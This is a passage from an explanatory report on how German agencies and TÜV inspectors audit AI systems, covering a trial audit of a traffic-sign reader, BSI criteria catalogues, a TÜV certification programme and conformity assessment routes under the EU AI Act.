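Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sign reader may misread at most 2% of the signs on German roads. If it misreads 1 of 100 randomly chosen signs, its observed error rate is 1%, but with so few signs the true rate could be as high as 4.7% (at 95% confidence), so it fails. If it misreads 10 of 1,000, the observed rate is the same but the upper limit falls to about 1.7%, so it passes.

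This method is more exact than anything in the 2021 plan, although someone still has to choose the 2%. The result also holds only for signs drawn at random from the defined setting, so deliberate attacks, such as putting stickers on signs, need separate tests. In practice, auditors at TÜV Austria often found more basic faults. Some makers had let test data leak into training, and others had defined the setting poorly or could not detect when the inputs drifted.

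The workshop's talk on biometrics covered a field where audits were already routine. Test schemes for face and fingerprint readers, such as those of the FIDO industry alliance and the Common Criteria, limit the false acceptance rate (the share of impostors a system lets in) and require defences against forgeries. But a low rate among ordinary impostors does not rule out an attack on the neural network itself. A face scanner that admits only one stranger in 100,000 might still admit an attacker every time if he wears glasses with a pattern computed to fool it.

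The speaker proposed adding three checks to the existing schemes. Examiners would test the network against such attacks, verify that it relies on the face and not, say, on the background, and assess how easily an attacker could build a substitute for the model by querying it. Extending an established scheme is easier than inventing one, because the test laboratories and the limits for ordinary errors already exist.

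### Missing scoring rules and a vehicle audit

The 2022 paper set out a plan to write scoring rules for every cell of the matrix within a year and then update the matrix. Thirteen months later, Arndt von Twickel, a BSI official who co-wrote both whitepapers, presented the matrix at a conference of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In *Towards Secure AI Systems* (2023), he added two dimensions, one for the conditions of each use case and one for research developments over time, and proposed covering them by comparing several matrices. The extension was modest because the 2022 paper had already suggested comparing applications and dates.

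His slides contained no scoring rules. Without such rules, a rise from 4 to 6 might mean that audit methods have improved or only that the scorer was more generous, so the matrix cannot yet serve its intended purpose.

Von Twickel reported more results from AIMobilityAuditPrep, a BSI project that tried out an audit of AI in vehicles. The project team looked for gaps in existing vehicle standards and wrote 50 general requirements, some based on the safety standard ISO 26262. To test the requirements, the team compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic-sign assistant, giving the most weight to how feasible testing would be. The assistant does not directly control the car, so it was not the most dangerous function the team could have chosen.

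The network read more than 99% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The example audit then applied three of the requirements in four checks:

| Requirement | Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stay within the worst case allowed | Accuracy above 90% in heavy rain | 2,031 of 2,580 correct (78.72%) | Failed |
| Errors stay within the worst case allowed | Accuracy above 90% under a PGD attack | 552 of 2,580 correct (21.40%) | Failed |
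| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Inspection of the source code | Three separate data sets | Passed |
| An explanation shows whether the network works as intended | Map of the most influential parts of the picture | Network relied on the sign's figures, colours or shape | Passed |

PGD is one of the step-by-step attacks that exploit full knowledge of the network.

The network failed both checks that had a numerical limit and passed both that relied on an examiner's judgement. The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. An examiner can confirm from source code that no picture is in two data sets, but different pictures of the same physical sign could still be in separate sets, which would then not be independent. The last check uses an explanation as evidence that a network is sound, which the BSI itself called questionable in 2025. The 90% limit is the sort of pass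 mark that the 2021 plan lacked, though the slides give no reason for the figure.

A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was already running in June 2023. It was to apply the requirements to more complex, industry-grade systems and produce a technical guideline for approving vehicles. Of all the later German work, the two vehicle projects are most clearly connected to the whitepapers. Von Twickel cited the 2022 matrix, listed both papers among the BSI's publications, and described a modular catalogue and toolbox built up from use cases, as in the 2021 sequence. His slides credit a picture to the AI lab of the car-parts supplier ZF but do not list the projects' partners.

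### The BSI's catalogues

Von Twickel's slides list cloud services, finance and language models among the fields from which the BSI wanted to gather experience. The BSI has published catalogues of audit criteria related to all three.

AIC4, the scheme for cloud services, appeared in February 2021, three months before the first whitepaper, so the whitepaper cannot have been its source, although the BSI was working on both. AIC4 adds AI criteria to C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage risks systematically, and AIC4 requires it to include AI-specific attacks among those risks.

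AIC4 is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. An auditor examines the provider's processes and writes a report, which customers can use to judge whether the service is secure enough for them. According to the BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the agency neither selects the auditors nor reviews their reports, and customers bear any remaining risk. The agency also considers it unresolved how far robustness or explainability can be audited. AIC4 therefore requires providers to analyse these matters themselves, take suitable measures and document the limits. A provider with a weak network could meet such a criterion by describing the weakness honestly, so customers would learn very little from the report unless they read it closely. The BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues.

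In 2025 the BSI published two catalogues of criteria, one for AI in finance and one for generative AI in public administration. The finance catalogue combines questions about procedures with technical tests and links each criterion to articles of the AI Act, according to the consultancy iason (2025). The administration catalogue is a non-binding guide for federal bodies. It covers a system's whole life, including decommissioning, and calls for risk analysis, documentation and regular review.

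Nicole Trebel, a consultant quoted in usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), recommends both catalogues as templates for internal rules but notes that they prescribe no specific methods, thresholds or test procedures. An auditor could therefore require a bank to test its fraud detector for robustness, but the two would have to agree on the attack and the pass mark, so two banks could meet the same criterion with very different systems. Trebel adds that the BSI regards meeting the criteria as only a "possible contribution" to compliance with the AI Act. Her colleague Raphael Heinlein thinks the catalogues are detailed enough for audits and says such audits are already under way in finance. The firm, usd, sells such services, so its staff have a reason both to praise the catalogues and to stress how much outside help companies need.

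QUAIDAL, also from 2025, covers training data. It defines ten quality criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, and assigns 143 metrics and methods to them, as heise online's *Data quality* reports. For instance, a developer checking whether a data set is representative would record the relevant characteristics of the population, check that the data cover rare combinations of them, and give some subgroups more weight if necessary. QUAIDAL is meant to make the AI Act's quality requirements for the data behind high-risk systems practical. The BSI released it as a draft for comment, with machine-readable versions on GitHub. Of the BSI's catalogues, it is the closest to the toolbox in the 2021 plan, but it covers only one of the five phases.

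In July 2026 the BSI published a draft of the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, or A5. Its first part is a baseline module of criteria for any AI system. usd's *A5* (2026) describes the architecture as the BSI's first set of criteria and audit methods for the trustworthiness of AI systems, which is true only if one disregards the narrower AIC4. The comment period ended on 31 August 2026, and in early December the draft was still the latest known version.

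The audit method follows C5 and is based on ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for audits other than those of financial statements. In a C5 audit, the provider describes its system and its controls, which are the rules and procedures meant to keep the system secure. The auditor then judges whether the controls are suitable on a given date. In the more demanding version, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period of months.

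Suppose a criterion required developers to test each new version of a network against attacks. An A5 auditor would read the test procedure, interview the people responsible, pick several versions from the past six months and look for their test records. The report would note any version in that sample that had been released untested. But the auditor would not necessarily attack the network, and finding every record in order would not show that the tests were strong. The matrix helps to explain this focus on processes and records, because the BSI and its partners had found them much easier to audit than a network's behaviour.

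The BSI published catalogues for particular fields before a general baseline, which matches the order in the 2021 whitepaper, where use cases come first. But the only documented connection of A5, QUAIDAL and the finance and administration catalogues to the whitepapers is that the BSI published them all. The accounts by usd and heise online mention neither whitepaper, and the similar order does not show that the BSI derived the baseline from its earlier catalogues.

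### The joint TÜV programme

In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* promised the TÜV companies' joint certification programme for the end of the year, and in November the association set the start of regular operation for 2027. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three certifications that companies can choose separately:

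- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and security requirements for systems outside the high-risk area.
- **AI Risk Coverage** assesses the risks of a particular use and how the provider limits them, through documents and on-site inspections.
- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected inputs.

Only AI Assurance is described as including tests of the system's behaviour. A buyer who sees "TÜV-certified" on an AI product therefore needs to ask which of the three it passed and, for AI Assurance, which properties the examiners tested.

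The software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege ("Pflege" means nursing care) were the partners in the pilot. TÜV-Verband calls the pilot a success. According to Hesse, its lessons will still be worked into the final criteria, so the version customers buy may differ from the one the partners tried.

The TÜV AI.Lab developed the programme. Hesse dates the lab to 2023, but the 2022 paper already lists a "TÜV AI Lab" as the affiliation of two authors, so the lab presumably existed in some form before its official founding. The TÜV association also co-published both whitepapers. These ties make some influence likely, but they do not show that the programme's criteria came from the whitepapers or the matrix.

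TÜV Austria was already selling its own certification. Ten days after the September announcement, its joint venture TRUSTIFAI told companies in a press release that they need not wait for "future certification programmes" (APA-OTS, *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, 2026). TRUSTIFAI's managing director, Michael Weberberger, added that the necessary methods and tests already exist. His claim is much more confident than the 2022 paper, which two TÜV Austria employees had co-written. Both the claim and the paper can be right about a narrow, well-defined application, but the release gives no test results that would overturn the paper's verdict on security and robustness in general.

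## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes or if the safety of a regulated product depends on it. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show that it meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The Act has three procedures for this, which do not always involve an outside examiner.

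### Which systems take which route

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas. According to the text of Article 43 on activeMind.legal, providers in seven of these areas assess their own systems, a procedure called internal control. The seven are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

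A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks its technical documentation against the Act, and confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the software match that documentation. These steps come from Annex VI, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. No outsider has to see the documentation before the software is sold. Some providers can avoid this procedure by concluding that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must record their reasons and register the system, though the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the registration form.

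Biometrics, the eighth area, is the only one in Annex III that can require a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU state to carry out assessments. It covers remote identification (such as picking a face out of a crowd), sorting people by biometric traits, and recognising emotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, whether the provider may choose internal control depends on harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a system that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Common specifications are the Commission's substitute for them. If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body. Delays to the standards therefore make outside assessment more likely for biometric systems.

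If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, so private inspection companies do not get this work. They also do not get it for scanners that only confirm a person's claimed identity, because the Act does not classify these as high-risk. Such scanners include many of the face and fingerprint readers discussed at the 2021 workshop.

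According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and continues to monitor the quality management system. It can demand further tests and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It gets full access to the training and test data where its work requires this, but it may see the trained model's parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. TÜV-Verband had argued for comprehensive access during the negotiations, and the Act grants this more fully for data than for models.

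The third route is for products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. They keep their existing assessment procedure, and whoever carries it out also checks the AI requirements. The skin-cancer app that TÜV Austria assessed would probably take this route, since medical device law normally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software. The 2026 amendment clarified that adding AI to a product does not in itself require the maker to hire a notified body. A toymaker that may assess its own product after applying the harmonised standards for toys can still do so if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

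None of the three routes covers cars, trains or aircraft. The Act leaves them under their own laws, which are to add matching AI requirements later. The amendment moved machinery into the same group, and the matching requirements for machinery are to apply by 2 August 2028. The traffic-sign reader in the BSI's trial audit would come under vehicle approval law. Much of the practical work that followed the whitepapers also concerns vehicles, so it is of little direct relevance to assessments under the Act.

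### A date that keeps moving

The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The postponement appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first original date.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their provider significantly changes the design. Under the European Union's amendment, even new units of the same type and model are exempt. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. How long a neural network stays exempt may depend largely on how much retraining counts as a significant change in design. The 2021 paper left open a similar question about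 repeat audits.

In a May 2022 paper, BSI, TÜV-Verband and Fraunhofer HHI expected the Act to start applying within two to three years, and wanted audit methods ready by then. The Act's first rules, including its bans on certain practices, did take effect within that period, in February 2025. The high-risk requirements, for which auditors need the methods, will apply to Annex III systems about five and a half years after the paper's publication and to products just over six years after it.

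The amendment's stated reasons for the delay are late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities and assessment frameworks. This fits the 2022 paper's warning that requirements, methods and tools were not ready. But the amendment does not mention the paper, and its reasons are mostly administrative problems that could delay standards even if the science were settled.

### Articles 9 to 15 and the two papers

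| Article | Subject | Coverage in the two papers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Both recommend it; among the highest scores in the 2022 matrix |
| 10 | Data quality and bias | Both discuss data quality; the 2022 paper leaves out bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Part of "traceability" in the 2022 matrix |
| 12 | Automatic logging | Part of "traceability" in the 2022 matrix |
| 13 | Transparency for the system's users | Partly, through explanation methods |
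| 14 | Human oversight | The 2022 paper leaves it out |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The main subject of both, with the least mature methods |

An auditor who relied only on the 2022 matrix would therefore miss human oversight and part of the article on data. The matrix also leaves out data privacy, which falls mainly under the EU's data protection law but can't be fully separated from bias. To check whether a skin-cancer detector works less well for black patients, for example, a provider may need records of patients' ethnic origin, which the law specially protects. A new Article 4a allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would suffice, and requires them to delete it afterwards.

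The Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained the overlapping subjects in the table, and it named poisoned training data and adversarial examples as threats before the first whitepaper came out. The overlap is therefore not evidence that the whitepapers shaped the Act. The draft did have a documented influence on the 2022 whitepaper, whose seven aspects were selected from the draft's technical requirements.

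### European standards

Articles 9 to 15 give little guidance on measurement. Article 9 requires providers to set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators knew these were missing. European standards are supposed to provide the detail.

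The European standards bodies published EN 18286, on quality management, in 2026. Their standards on risk management (18228), cybersecurity (18282), and logging and human oversight (18229) were still drafts. Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the Commission has cited that standard in the Official Journal, and no citation of EN 18286 has been confirmed.

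A quality management standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who approves a new version and who handles complaints. It can require a test procedure without setting the score a network must reach. Standards for risk management, logging and oversight also deal largely with procedures and records. The cybersecurity standard is more likely to include technical tests, but none of the four standards is known to set numerical limits for attacks or errors. Such limits are unlikely because the Act's structure requires the same standards to work for both an exam grader and a lift controller. The pass marks that the 2021 paper lacked will probably have to come from standards for particular products or from the providers themselves.

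The European Union's amendment helps somewhat with the first of these. It requires the Commission to ask the standards bodies, without undue delay, for documents that combine the AI requirements with those of particular product laws. A combined standard for medical devices could go into more detail than a general one. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where it can limit some AI requirements because product law already gives enough protection. Makers of medical devices therefore don't yet know exactly what their examiners will check.

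### Evidence of influence

Fraunhofer HHI (2021) presented the first whitepaper as a contribution to the European debate on regulation, but that is the publisher's own description. The slides that von Twickel presented at ENISA's conference are better evidence that EU officials knew about the work. In them, BSI (2023) stated that methods and tools for putting the AI Act into practice either did not exist or were not yet practical enough. The presentation brought the matrix to an audience at an EU agency, but it does not show that ENISA adopted it.

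The closest tie is to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose researchers Ronan Hamon and Henrik Junklewitz co-wrote the 2022 paper. They had also co-written an EU report on attacks on self-driving cars, which a workshop talk presented and the whitepaper then summarised. The whitepaper also cites two ENISA reports on AI security. In all these documented cases, the German project took ideas from EU bodies. Hamon and Junklewitz may also have taken ideas from the project back to the Commission, but their co-authorship does not prove it.

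The whitepapers may also have had influence through Germany's own standards work. More than 570 experts in nine working groups helped with the second edition of DIN and DKE's *Standardization Roadmap AI* (2023). The groups' subjects included security and safety, testing and certification, and mobility, all of which the whitepapers cover. Whether the roadmap drew on the whitepapers is unknown. A citation would show that its experts knew them, but would show influence only if it supported a particular recommendation. The same is true of citations in reports from ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, and no citation of that kind has come to light.

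There is no documented link between the whitepapers and any provision of the Act, EN 18286 or the draft standards. EU laws rarely credit technical papers, so the lack of citations in the Act is weak evidence against any influence. Resemblance is also poor evidence that the whitepapers had an influence. For instance, the amendment introduces a list of codes that define what a notified body may assess. The list separates symbolic AI from machine learning, much as the 2021 paper separated symbolic from connectionist AI, but textbooks had made that distinction for decades.

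### Germany's implementing law

EU states had to name the authorities that would enforce the Act by 2 August 2025, according to the German government's bill (Deutscher Bundestag, *Drucksache 21/4594*). Germany published its law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt) on 28 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy networks, supervises most AI systems. Financial supervisors and existing product authorities handle their own fields.

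The BSI holds its two main jobs under the law only until Germany names its market surveillance authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

One of the BSI's jobs is to authorise notified bodies for biometric systems. For example, a TÜV company that wants to assess systems that identify faces in video applies for the codes for remote biometric identification and for AI that processes images. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, assesses the company's competence and independence. If the company meets the requirements, the BSI authorises it and notifies the Commission and the other EU states. The authorisation takes effect if none of them objects. The BSI could therefore have to decide on applications from companies that co-wrote its whitepapers. DAkkS's separate assessment reduces this conflict of interest but does not fully remove it.

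The BSI also works with the Federal Network Agency to write instructions for checking whether high-risk systems meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, with separate arrangements for finance. It reports suspected violations to the responsible authority and works on the Commission's guidelines and on harmonised standards. Through these legal duties, the BSI could bring the whitepapers' findings on attacks and defences into official tests. The law does not mention the whitepapers, though, and the BSI's general expertise is enough to explain why it has these duties.

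The law designates no notified body, and no notified body is confirmed to have an AI Act designation. For regulated products, the European Union's amendment temporarily allows existing notified bodies, such as those that assess medical devices, to check the AI requirements too. An authority must have confirmed that they meet certain conditions, including independence and technical competence. These bodies must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules take effect. Biometrics has no such arrangement and an earlier start date, so a shortage of notified bodies would affect it most.

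### Who should do the testing

In 2026 TÜV-Verband called for independent tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such tests would fall outside the three routes, because the Act regulates these models separately, under the Commission's supervision. TÜV-Verband's members sell inspections and would be natural candidates to do the testing, so the association's support for it is weak evidence that it is worth the cost.

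There are still good reasons for outside assessment. Under internal control, the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the attack, and profits if the system passes. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared software libraries and showed that the choice of attack alone can make a weak network look robust. Outside auditors also find mistakes that can be detected without advanced methods. TÜV Austria's auditors, for example, found test data that had leaked into training, which makes a system look more accurate than it is.

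Critics of the Act object first to its cost. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. A compulsory outside audit would add fees and waiting time. The changes do reduce some paperwork. For example, they let companies somewhat above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms use the simplified documentation form that the Act already offered to smaller ones.

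Certifiers' limited capacity is a more immediate problem. *AI Assessment in Practice*, which describes a certification scheme, found in 2024 that certifiers urgently needed to expand their capacity and that practical methods for assessing trustworthiness were lacking. If every hiring tool and exam-grading system needed assessment by a notified body in December 2027, many providers could face delays because there were too few qualified examiners.

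The objection about methods is harder to answer, and the whitepapers supply much of the evidence for it. If nobody can reliably establish that a large network is robust, an outside examiner can't either, and the certificate may give buyers more confidence than the tests justify. Notified bodies are also only partly independent, because the providers they examine choose and pay them, which gives them a commercial reason to be lenient.

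The strength of these objections depends on what the examiner is asked to check. Outsiders can already judge whether test data were independent, records are complete and the provider chose a reasonable threshold. Those checks are probably worth paying for in high-stakes uses such as hiring. A certificate of robustness for a large model is much harder to justify, whoever issues it.
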